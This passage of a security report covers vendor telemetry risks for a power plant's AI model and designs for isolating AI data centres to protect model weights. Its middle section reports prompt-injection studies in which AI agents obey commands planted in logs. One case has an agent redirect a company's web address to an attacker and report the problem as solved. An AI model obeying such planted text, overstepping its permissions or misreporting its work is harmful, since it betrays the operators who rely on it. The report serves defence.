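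Waiting for the next scheduled transfer adds to the delay from any cooldown. With a three-day cooldown and weekly transfers, a fix arrives three to 10 days after publication, with an average of six and a half days. With quarterly transfers, the average is about seven weeks. Sonatype suggests also sending in signed lists of newly discovered flaws on a regular schedule, so that staff can compare them with a record of what they have installed. The record has to include version numbers. In one flight-control program that Sonatype analysed, a third of the components had no usable version, so the scan reported no flaws in them even if they had some.

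An isolated site can often safely wait longer than a connected one to install security patches, because an attacker on the internet cannot reach a flaw in a login page that only plant staff can open. This does not apply to a flaw in software that reads incoming data. A malformed Parquet file would pass through the diode with the ordinary readings, so a three-week delay in patching would leave the plant exposed for three weeks.

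The plant should therefore base the delay on what can reach the flaw. It could hold routine library updates for two weeks but bring in a fix for an exposed parser within a day, after comparing the new code with the previous version. PyPI likewise advises users to let security fixes skip the delay. The fast route needs at least as many checks as the slow one, because LiteLLM's attacker got through while the company was hurrying to release fixes.

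## How can vendor telemetry open a path inward?

Tracking the turbine model's performance helps the power plant decide when the model needs an update. Suppose the plant runs the model on its own server and pays an outside vendor to watch for drift. A monitoring agent, a small program on the server, sends the vendor the model's features, forecasts and error messages every minute. Unlike the AI agents described earlier, this agent need not use AI.

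Vendor telemetry is meant to send data out, but it can let an attacker in by three routes. The vendor's reply to each report can carry instructions. The monitoring agent may have wide permissions on the server and accept new content from the vendor. The telemetry may also contain text from an outsider, which can cause harm when other software or an AI model reads it.

### What comes back in the reply

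Most monitoring services collect telemetry over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that web browsers use:

1. The monitoring agent opens a connection to the vendor's server and checks the server's certificate.
2. The agent sends a batch of measurements.
3. The server replies with a status code, such as 200 for success, and often a body of further data.
4. The agent reads the body and acts on anything its code recognises.

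The status code in the server's reply is enough to confirm receipt, but vendors also use the body to send things such as new settings or a command to upload a file for support staff. Some products check with the vendor's server that their licence is still valid, so anyone who controls that server can switch them off. A product that updates itself may also receive code this way. A firewall that allows only outbound connections lets all of this through because it arrives as ordinary replies.

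FireEye found that the SolarWinds attackers' backdoor disguised its messages as the usage reports that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds, and received its commands in the replies.

Malware already inside the network can receive commands through the status code alone. If an attacker who controls the vendor's server can choose among four codes, each reply carries two bits. At one report a minute, that is 2,880 bits a day, or 360 characters, which is enough for a few short commands.

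### Privileged monitoring agents

In July 2024, a faulty update to the monitoring agent for CrowdStrike's Falcon security product crashed computers around the world. Part of this agent, called the Falcon sensor, runs inside the Windows kernel, which makes it harder for malware to hide from the sensor. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor new descriptions of suspicious behaviour to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the July update was meant to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques.

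The new content required the sensor to check 21 values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The sensor read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* explains that a bug in CrowdStrike's automated checker let the faulty content pass. CrowdStrike then released it, relying on tests from March.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that a CrowdStrike update left more than 8 million Windows systems stuck restarting. According to the article, CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, so it was available for only 78 minutes. Many computers crashed before they could fetch the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back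 online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

This was an accident, but an attacker who controlled the same channel could have reached the same computers. The content was data for the sensor to interpret rather than a program, so the attacker would probably have needed to exploit a flaw in the sensor to run their own code.

A two-hour delay would have protected a customer from the faulty version. At the time, CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the sensor but not this kind of content.

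A program that monitors a model needs much less access than one that hunts for malware. The plant can run it under an account with no administrator rights and let it read only the folder that holds features and forecasts. Faulty content would then normally stop the program and leave the server running.

### Access tokens in the vendor's hands

Some vendors log in to the customer's systems to fetch data, rather than waiting for the customer to send it. They use an access token the customer has given them, and anyone who steals the token can log in the same way.

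Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams from the company Salesloft, had this kind of access to customers' Salesforce records. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from at least 8 to 18 August 2025. According to CyberScoop, Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) describes how the attacker searched the stolen records for credentials, including AWS access keys and tokens for the data storage service Snowflake. These credentials could give the attacker a way into customers' cloud systems.

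Drift is a sales tool, but attackers have since done the same with Anodot, a vendor that monitors customers' business data for unusual patterns. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* describes an April 2026 campaign in which thieves used tokens stolen from such a vendor, mostly to take data from Snowflake. Snowflake found no breach of its own systems. More than a dozen companies lost data, according to press reports collected by the security company Mitiga. One victim was the video company Vimeo. Its notice, quoted in Security Affairs' *ShinyHunters exploit Anodot incident to target Vimeo*, lists technical data, video titles and some customers' email addresses.

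Braintrust, which helps companies test and monitor AI applications, stored the API keys its customers use for paid access to AI models. In May 2026, it found that hackers had entered one of its AWS accounts and had probably obtained those keys. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that at least one customer was affected and three more noticed suspicious jumps in their use of AI models. Braintrust advised all customers to replace their keys.

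Customers can make such tokens less useful to a thief by limiting each one to the data the vendor needs, making it expire quickly, and accepting it only from the vendor's network addresses. If the customer sends the data to the vendor instead, the vendor doesn't need a token that gives access to the customer's systems.

### Text that outsiders put in logs

Programs often log what a user typed when something went wrong, so an outsider can write text into the log without breaking in. Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021, let attackers exploit this in Log4j, a free logging library that many Java programs use. Vulnerable versions treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to look up an address. An attacker could enter such text in a username field, for example, and Log4j would contact the attacker's server, then download and run code from it. The flaw received the maximum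 severity score of 10, and US officials estimated that it affected hundreds of millions of devices.

An outbound diode would have stopped a server behind it from downloading the code, but it would still have sent the text to the computer that analyses the logs. If that computer used a vulnerable version of Log4j and had internet access, the attack would have worked there instead.

An AI agent can run a command planted in a log even if the logging software has no flaws. Companies use AI agents to read logs and to diagnose and fix faults. Shah (2026) tested in *LogJack* whether instructions hidden in cloud logs could take control of such agents. Shah ran 32 attack texts five times each on eight models, for 160 trials per model. Some of the texts imitated ordinary repair advice, with invented procedure numbers. The test software intercepted the agents' commands so that none took effect.

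The prompt allowed the agent to fix problems in one set of trials, and in another told it to investigate but not fix anything. Shah also used ten harmless logs to measure how often the models issued dangerous commands anyway. The last two columns come from trials in which the agent could make fixes.

| Model | Issued the planted command, fixes allowed | Issued the planted command, fixes forbidden | Issued any dangerous command | Issued any dangerous command, harmless logs |
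|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but the attack texts still seem to have influenced it. It issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials, but in none with harmless logs. It had also flagged the attack in 71.9% of trials, so recognising an attack did not always stop it from issuing a dangerous command.

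Microsoft's filter for detecting such instructions caught one of the 32 texts, and Google's caught none. Both filters recognised the same texts without the surrounding log format. Shah thinks the format made the texts look like normal operations. The most reliable defence on Shah's list is to give the agent read-only tools. An agent that has to make changes should get a person's approval first. Shah wrote all the attack texts and let the agents attempt any command, so a more restricted agent in real use should do better.

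Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, has tried similar attacks on commercial products. Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps, and the key for submitting a report is public by design. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker can submit a false error with a "resolution" that contains a command. When a developer asks an AI coding agent to fix the error, the agent may run the command with the developer's permissions.

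Tenet found 2,388 organisations exposed to this attack. More than 100 AI agents acted on Tenet's test errors, even when told to ignore them, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry responded with a content filter. Shah's results suggest that a filter alone will miss a lot.

In August 2026, Tenet demonstrated an attack through a firewall that was working correctly. Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for other companies, blocked a malicious request but logged its text, including the attacker's instructions. When an analyst asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review the log, the agent followed those instructions, pointed the targeted company's web address at the attacker's server and reported the problem as solved. It could do this only because it had permission to change the company's address records. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking'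 Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* gives Tenet's success rate as nine times out of ten.

The turbine model's telemetry is mostly numbers, apart from maintenance notes and error messages that quote faulty input, so it offers fewer opportunities for this kind of attack. A public chatbot is much more exposed because its logs are mostly text from strangers.

Telemetry may also become training data. *An update on our recent security incident*, by the AI coding tool maker Cursor, mentions stored records of coding sessions that the company had permission to use for training. An attacker who got enough text into such records could try to poison the next model. An outbound diode would let the text leave the plant, and the poisoned model could later return as a signed update.

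### One monitoring service, connected three ways

If an attacker takes over the vendor that monitors the turbine model, what they can do next depends on how the plant connects the monitoring agent.

With **a direct HTTPS connection**, the attacker can send any setting, command or update that the monitoring agent accepts, and can try to exploit flaws in the code that reads replies. If the attacker gets a program running on the plant's server, that program can connect to any address on the internet. The plant keeps all features with this arrangement.

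**An outbound proxy with an allow list** is a server that makes connections on behalf of other programs, but only to approved addresses. It would have blocked the usual Log4Shell download and the SolarWinds backdoor's commands, because both came from the attackers' own servers. It does little against a compromised vendor, whose address has to be on the list. Malware could also send stolen data to the attacker's own account with a legitimate vendor on the list, as with Azure's approved destinations.

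The plant could tighten the proxy by having it decrypt each reply and replace it with a fixed acknowledgment. The monitoring agent would then have to trust the proxy's certificate, which some products do not allow. If the proxy waits for the vendor's reply before sending the acknowledgment, the delay can carry information, as it can in the Naval Research Laboratory's pump. If the proxy sends it immediately, the plant no longer knows whether the vendor received the data.

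A diode can let logs leave the plant's network while blocking all traffic back in. A relay on the business network receives the telemetry and forwards it to the vendor over HTTPS, and the vendor's replies stop at the relay. An attacker can still read the telemetry and might take over the relay, but cannot send anything back through the diode. The attacker could instead deceive the plant's staff, for example with a false drift warning that persuades them to install an "urgent" update. Staff should check any warning against the plant's own records before acting on it.

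The diode also requires changes to the monitoring software. Many monitoring agents keep each report until the vendor confirms it, and the diode blocks that confirmation. At 100 kilobytes a minute, unconfirmed reports would fill 10 gigabytes of disk in about 69 days. The gateway software on the plant's side therefore has to confirm receipt itself, and numbering the reports lets the relay detect missing ones.

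| Connection | What a compromised vendor can still do | What the plant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct HTTPS | Read telemetry, change settings, send commands or code that the monitoring agent accepts, and connect any malware to other servers | Nothing |
| Proxy with an allow list | The same, except that malware can reach only approved addresses | Little, though staff must update the list when the vendor's addresses change |
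| Outbound diode | Read telemetry and mislead staff | Remote support, live configuration, online licence checks and confirmed delivery |

With the diode, a support engineer who wants more detailed logs has to ask someone at the plant to change the setting. That is a modest inconvenience for a model that forecasts a month ahead, but it would matter more during a fault that staff could not fix without the vendor.

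### What telemetry reveals to a vendor

None of the three connections keeps the telemetry secret from the vendor. The vendor learns which turbine is likely to fail, in addition to the clues to plant activity that CISA warns about. That information could help a saboteur choose a target or an energy trader anticipate an outage. A vendor that receives both features and forecasts could also train a copy of the model. With four turbines and hourly forecasts, it would collect 35,040 examples a year.

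Telemetry from language models usually reveals more, because a prompt can contain anything a user pastes into it. eSecurity Planet's *Hack the AI Brain* describes a flaw in LangSmith, a service that records what AI applications do. The flaw let an attacker take over a user's account if the user visited a malicious web page. Miggo, which found the flaw, reports that an attacker could have read developers' hidden instructions to their models, as well as data returned from internal databases. LangSmith has fixed the flaw.

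How long the vendor keeps the data affects how much a thief can take. According to tianpan.co's *The AI Observability Leak* (2026), LangSmith's hosted service keeps ordinary records for 14 days and records with user feedback for 400 days. Clicking "thumbs down" on an answer can therefore keep a private conversation on the vendor's servers for more than a year.

Contract terms and privacy settings give only limited protection. Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) describes a test that put canary tokens in two million prompts. A canary token is a unique decoy, such as a false password, that alerts its owner when somebody uses it. The test exposed breaches at three companies that run AI models for others, and showed that some providers kept data despite settings that forbade it. The model marketplace OpenRouter then removed 125 endpoints from its list of those that keep no data (The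 Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026).

A leak of telemetry can also give an attacker a way in, as happened to Cursor in October 2026. Cursor had shared records of some users' coding sessions with Fireworks, a company that trains and runs AI models for others. Fireworks had more than 10,000 customers and suffered two breaches that month, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Cursor gives this sequence:

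1. An attacker obtained the access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied the session records.
2. A few records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to enter some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used.
3. The attacker found another credential in the data from these internal systems. With it, they put a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension on the server that supplied Cursor's extension marketplace.
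4. Up to 5,000 users may have received the malicious copy during the 11 hours or so before Cursor removed it.

The storage key was read-only, so no one could have changed anything with it alone. Cursor reports that the breach exposed API credentials (keys that let programs use a service) belonging to fewer than 0.01% of its customers.

Removing credentials before sharing data is sensible but hard to do perfectly. If 0.1% of 10 million records contain a password and a filter catches 99% of those passwords, 100 remain. The filtering software can also fail. Cybersecurity Help's *Inclusion of Sensitive Information in Log Files in langsmith-sdk* (2026) describes a flaw that put sensitive information into logs when LangSmith's software handled streamed text.

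Sending less data is safer. Analytics services often need only basic account details. When attackers took data from Mixpanel, an analytics vendor that OpenAI used, they got only items such as names, email addresses and approximate locations. Such details can help attackers write convincing scam emails, but they don't give access to other systems.

The turbine vendor may not need individual readings either. One common measure of drift, the population stability index, compares the share of readings in each range now (*pᵢ*) with the share during training (*qᵢ*):

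PSI = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*).

Suppose 80% of vibration readings were below 3 mm/s during training and 60% are now. With two ranges, the index is

(0.6 − 0.8) ln(0.6 / 0.8) + (0.4 − 0.2) ln(0.4 / 0.2) ≈ 0.20.

A common rule of thumb is that anything above 0.1 is worth investigating. The plant could calculate the shares itself and send only those, once a day. The vendor could still detect the drift, but would need to ask the plant for the readings to find out which turbine caused it.

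## Can a large AI data centre be isolated?

Developers of the largest AI models could protect their weights by keeping them in a data centre that has no internet connection and can send out only a little data. Two groups published designs for such data centres in 2026. Their main concern is theft, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

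### Five levels of security

Both designs are meant to reach the highest of the five security levels that RAND (2024), a US research organisation, introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level corresponds to a more capable kind of attacker than the one below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Protection for the weights | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption and access controls, usually in an ordinary cloud | Not specified |
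| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Storage on servers only, never on laptops | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard even for authorised staff | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | 8 |

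A top-priority operation, at the upper end, is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

RAND developed the scale with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most such operations. The levels reflect expert judgement rather than test results.

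In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It also exempted models in production from complete isolation, because customers normally reach them over the internet. The 2026 designs avoid this problem by giving up most outside customers.

### The SL5 draft standard

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies. It is mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research. Such a company would get much of a model's value from internal use, so it would lose less by cutting the model off from customers.

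The company's research systems run on an outer network with no connection to any external network. This network can span several sites, including city offices. It contains weight enclaves, which are smaller networks for the systems that need direct access to the model's weights. These systems train the model, run it, or let researchers study its internals. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

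Code enters an enclave as follows:

1. A researcher writes the code in the outer network, because the draft bans interactive programming inside an enclave.
2. The company tests the finished code and signs it.
3. The AI chips in the enclave check the signature before running the code.
4. The results leave over a link with a hardware limit on its speed.

Experiments that the AI model writes for itself run outside the enclave, on confined machines with few permissions. The company doesn't have to review each experiment fully, because their code never runs next to the weights.

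Signing each program is not enough, because an attacker who controls the host computer might run approved operations in an unapproved order. For example, the attacker might run an operation that copies some weights into a temporary store, then another that exports the store's contents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip's firmware check the order of operations, or combining many operations into larger programs that the company can verify as a whole. They do not know whether either approach is practical for training.

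The draft describes both the outer network and the enclaves as air-gapped. An enclave is not air-gapped from the outer network by the usual definition, because the two exchange code, requests and results over a link. If the outer network spans several sites, its isolation depends on encryption, because data has to travel between buildings.

Each connection between sites therefore needs two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. If each device had a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker could exploit, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both did would be 0.25%. Two products that used the same cryptographic software would give less protection. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several such devices could secure a long-distance link against a state, and how to provide backups for devices that stop all traffic when they fail.

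The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They have no wireless devices, normally no windows, and at least two specially vetted people present at all times. Racks that process the weights have their own shielding, which cuts the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth. Incoming data goes through the staging area described earlier, whose screening remains a weak point.

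### Limiting how fast data can leave

The bandwidth cap, a limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, is there in case everything else fails. It assumes an attacker already has software running next to the weights and nobody has noticed. The time needed to steal the model is then

*t* = *sW* / *C*,

where *W* is the size of the weights in bits, *s* is the share of those bits the thief needs, and *C* is the cap in bits per second.

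Stealing 1 TB of weights takes about 93 days with a cap of 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) and 22 hours with a cap of 100 Mbit/s.

The model's legitimate output needs much less bandwidth. If each token takes 16 bits, which is enough to distinguish 65,536 different tokens, a model that produces 10,000 tokens a second needs only 0.16 Mbit/s. With the cap set at that rate, stealing 1 TB would take 579 days. The thief would also have to replace every legitimate answer with stolen data, which users would notice immediately. If monitoring forced the thief to hide the data in 1% of the output, the theft would take about 158 years.

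However, a thief may not need all 1 TB. RAND notes that models still work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, which shrinks a model stored at 16 bits per weight to a quarter of its size. Many models consist partly of separate components called experts, only some of which process each token. RAND warns that stealing perhaps 25% of such a model might give the thief dangerous capabilities. Rounding the weights and stealing only a quarter of the model would together reduce *s* to 1/16.

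| Cap | All the weights (1 TB) | 4-bit copy (250 GB) | A quarter of the 4-bit copy (62.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 71 years | 18 years |
| 0.16 Mbit/s | 579 days | 145 days | 36 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 83 minutes |

The cap in the first row is RAND's example for a server where trusted researchers may run any code. It lets out about 0.35% of a 1 TB model a year, within RAND's suggested limit of 1%. It would allow only about 56 tokens a second, so it suits a few researchers but not a busy service. Because thieves may find further ways to reduce the amount of data they need to steal, RAND advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their stored size.

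Limits on individual users are weaker than a limit on the whole system. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month and capping the number of accounts at, for example, 50. One dishonest researcher would need more than five years to take the 62.5 GB copy, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take it in less than six weeks.

The same problem arises if several enclaves hold the same model. With ten enclaves, each capped at 0.16 Mbit/s, an attacker who had entered all of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each. Copying the 62.5 GB would then take less than four days instead of 36. A developer should therefore apply the cap to the combined output of every enclave that holds the model.

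Thiergart and colleagues state that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the legitimate output that has to leave. If they aren't, the developer needs other controls. The assumption can fail for a popular service, since producing a million tokens a second would need 16 Mbit/s, enough to send the 62.5 GB copy out in under nine hours. It can also fail if small models become dangerous enough to need this protection.

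The developer can lower the cap by sending out less. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, or summarising results inside the enclave. The model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside could write the code. If reasoning made up 90% of the model's tokens, removing it would let the developer cut the cap to a tenth.

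A cap does little to protect small secrets. At 0.16 Mbit/s, ten megabytes of training code would take about eight minutes to send out. Thiergart (2025) warned in a talk, *Security*, that stealing a few lines of code can help a rival's research, which makes such secrets harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a separate RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, discusses how to protect this kind of knowledge. The cap also does not stop the distillation attacks described earlier.

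### Choosing a number for the cap

The draft standard requires developers to choose a cap that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales" but gives no figure, and Thiergart and colleagues list the specific thresholds as an open question. Until those thresholds are set, two companies could both follow the draft with caps that differ a hundredfold.

One way to choose the cap is to decide how long the weights have to stay secret. Protecting the 62.5 GB copy for two years would require a cap of about 7,900 bits per second, or roughly 500 tokens a second for the whole enclave. That might be enough for a research group that exports only conclusions, but it would be far too little for an enclave whose model writes code all day for thousands of experiments outside.

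This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely restrict legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. The calculations support the first view for small amounts of output and the second for a large service. They also show that the cap needs monitoring alongside it, because a theft that takes 36 days fails if someone detects it in the first week.

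### RAND's data centre for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a facility for inference (running trained models to get answers) but not for developing models. The design divides the facility into partitions and uses data diodes and formally verified protocols to control what passes between them.

Partitioning limits what an attacker gains by breaking into one part. For instance, the computer that receives queries does not need a copy of the weights. Formal verification of a protocol, the set of rules for exchanging messages, means proving mathematically that the rules have certain properties. One useful property would be that no message can leave the model's partition without passing a check. As with the seL4 kernel, such a proof covers only the stated properties, and it cannot show that an answer is harmless.

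Unlike the users of Srinivasan and Vasu's clinic terminal, a data centre's users are usually somewhere else, so queries have to travel in and answers have to travel out. With data diodes, that requires at least one in each direction. In a simple version, which may differ from RAND's layout, a query would travel like this:

1. A gateway outside the facility checks the user's identity, gives the query a number and sends it through an inbound diode.
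2. A small computer inside checks the query's format and passes it to the model's partition.
3. The model writes an answer.
4. A separate release partition checks the answer's format and length, and limits how fast answers can leave.
5. The answer goes through an outbound diode to the gateway, which uses the number to match it to the query.

Nothing can leave through the inbound diode, so the facility has to enforce its bandwidth cap only at the outbound one. But the two diodes form a loop, like the paired diodes described earlier, so an attacker can still communicate with the facility, although the messages must pass the checks and the rate is limited.

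Comer, who works at RAND, and Young describe a similar approach in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March 2026. They began with the losses a data centre's owner wants to prevent, then removed every step and feature the data centre could do without. The result is a special-purpose facility with fixed software, no networking, few staff on site and tight limits on physical deliveries. Its users must accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young conclude that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

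Freezing the software closes the update routes that attackers used against SolarWinds and LiteLLM. But any flaw in the software that reads queries remains until someone rebuilds the system, and the model's knowledge gradually goes out of date.

RAND acknowledges that its design is unsuitable for general use because of its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends facilities of this kind for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which excludes most commercial services. An emergency service would also have to check that it could tolerate any delays.

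RAND states that proven technologies are enough to build such a facility today. This is a large change from its 2024 view of SL5, likely in part because the new design does much less than a normal data centre. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so its claim rests on the separate technologies rather than on a complete, tested facility.

| | SL5 draft standard | RAND's inference data centre |
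|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Developing models and using them internally | Running finished models |
| Software | Changes often, but enclaves run only signed code | Fixed |
| Network isolation | Air gap around the outer network, capped link from each enclave | Partitions, data diodes and verified protocols |
| Main unresolved matter | Size of the cap, links between sites, vetting of staff | Detailed design and prototypes |

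The two designs could work together, with a company training a model in an enclave and a government agency running a copy in a separate inference facility. Someone would then have to carry the weights from the enclave to the facility, probably on an encrypted disk.

It makes sense to design for training and inference separately. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of existing standards, covers only data centres that have a single owner and tenant and train frontier models. It warns that the problem becomes much more complicated with other kinds of hardware, ownership or use, including inference.

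### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Network isolation does not stop someone who controls a server inside the data centre from reading the weights in its memory. Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but the computer normally has to decrypt them to use them. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, in a joint paper on confidential inference, consider them too immature for the scale and speed that AI needs.

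Confidential computing, a defence for cloud customers' data, can also hide a model's weights from the rest of the server. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a version for AI models. The weights arrive encrypted, and the server starts a protected virtual machine. The hardware then produces evidence of what software is running there, a step called attestation. If the evidence matches an approved configuration, a separate service releases the key, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights. The server's operator can run the service but can't read the model, the users' prompts or the answers.

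This can protect users as well as developers. Anthropic gives two reasons for using it: to secure model weights and to prove that users' data stays private.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, says the report strongly recommends it for SL4 and SL5 once it is available. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depended partly on the server's main processor. Chip makers' security claims also excluded physical attacks, which a state might well attempt.

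Confidential computing therefore works best alongside isolation. It can stop a dishonest administrator from copying the weights out of memory, while guards and locked rooms make physical attacks on the chips harder. If malicious code gets into the approved software, it will pass attestation and have access to the decrypted weights, but the bandwidth cap limits how quickly it can send them out.

### Training across several sites

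The largest training runs may use more than one data centre, which is difficult if each enclave has to stay within one facility. Each site calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights, and the sites combine their gradients. For a model with 1 TB of weights, a full gradient is also about 1 TB at the same precision. If the sites exchanged gradients every ten seconds, each would have to send 800 Gbit/s, which is 800,000 times a cap of 1 Mbit/s.

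Under the draft, any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit this might make distributed training infeasible. They speculate that some kinds of training could work if the sites exchanged disks once a day. This would require a training method that learned well when the sites worked separately for a day at a time.

Couriers could also carry far more data out than the capped link. One 1 TB disk a day averages 93 Mbit/s. The security of those weights would then depend on the disk's encryption, the protection of its key and the people who handled the disk.

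A developer could avoid the problem by training at a single site, if it could build one large enough. Otherwise it would need a network link that could withstand attack by a state. Thiergart and colleagues have asked for evidence on whether such a link is possible and say new evidence could change their requirements.

### Slower research

The ban on interactive programming would slow some research considerably. Suppose an engineer needs ten attempts to find out why a training run failed. If testing and signing each diagnostic program takes four hours, the engineer spends 40 hours waiting during a job that might otherwise take an afternoon. RAND notes that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives users full access to the weights, which RAND's rules would not allow on a normal network.

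The draft reduces this burden by letting researchers test new code quickly in the outer network, where they can use less sensitive models. RAND offers another option for SL3, in which engineers work freely with the weights on an isolated computer in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. That would make debugging much easier, but it relies on guards finding every hidden storage device.

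Staffing is another difficulty. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said that government-style restrictions on sharing information would make AI companies far too unproductive. She also said that engineers did not want to move to remote data centres, and that the US security clearance process was too slow for the industry. To address these problems, the 2026 draft allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the outer network, provided they are shielded rooms without phones, and sets up a private vetting system. The draft also says that private vetting would probably not be enough against a hostile state, because companies cannot lawfully use all the information available to a government.

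### Would any company accept it?

A sceptic could argue that no company in a competitive industry would accept these restrictions, and that companies would instead adopt something weaker and call it SL5. The draft makes this possible because each company's own security chief or site manager certifies its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question how much assurance that gives.

Companies were also far from meeting the standard when work on it began. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4. This was her own informal estimate, and it is now a year and a half old.

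The task force aims to let companies activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It does not expect them to isolate themselves immediately. A company that would reject severe restrictions now might accept them once its models became valuable or dangerous enough.

But a company could not act that quickly unless it had prepared years earlier, because shielded buildings take a long time to construct and chip makers have to include the security features before they finish a chip's design. The company would have to spend a lot of money on an option it might never use. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which suggests that their companies take the problem seriously, but according to the acknowledgements, contributing does not imply endorsement.

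Governments could change the incentives. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a given security level. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, go further, arguing that the US government should treat securing these companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A company's reluctance would then matter less, but the government would need to know what to require, and the draft does not yet specify the size of the cap.

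## When is isolation required, and when is it worth its cost?

AI companies can decide whether to isolate a data centre. Operators of US nuclear plants have less freedom, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to approve each plant's cyber security plan. The NRC doesn't require data diodes, although articles about them often say it does. Even so, every reactor operating in 2021 had committed to using one-way hardware.

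### US nuclear rules

The binding rule is *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, published in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. Operators must provide "high assurance" that their safety, security and emergency systems can withstand cyber attacks up to a severity that the NRC defines. They must have several layers of defence and be able to detect, respond to and recover from an attack. Neither this rule nor a newer alternative for some plants, eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, mentions diodes. The alternative requires "reasonable assurance" and lets the level of protection depend on how much harm an attack could do.

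Diodes appear in the guidance on how to meet the rule. In a 2022 draft of its main guide, the NRC describes one acceptable design, which puts the most important systems at Level 4 and allows data to flow only from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The NRC prefers hardware for enforcing this one-way flow. Operators may use a different design if it satisfies the rule.

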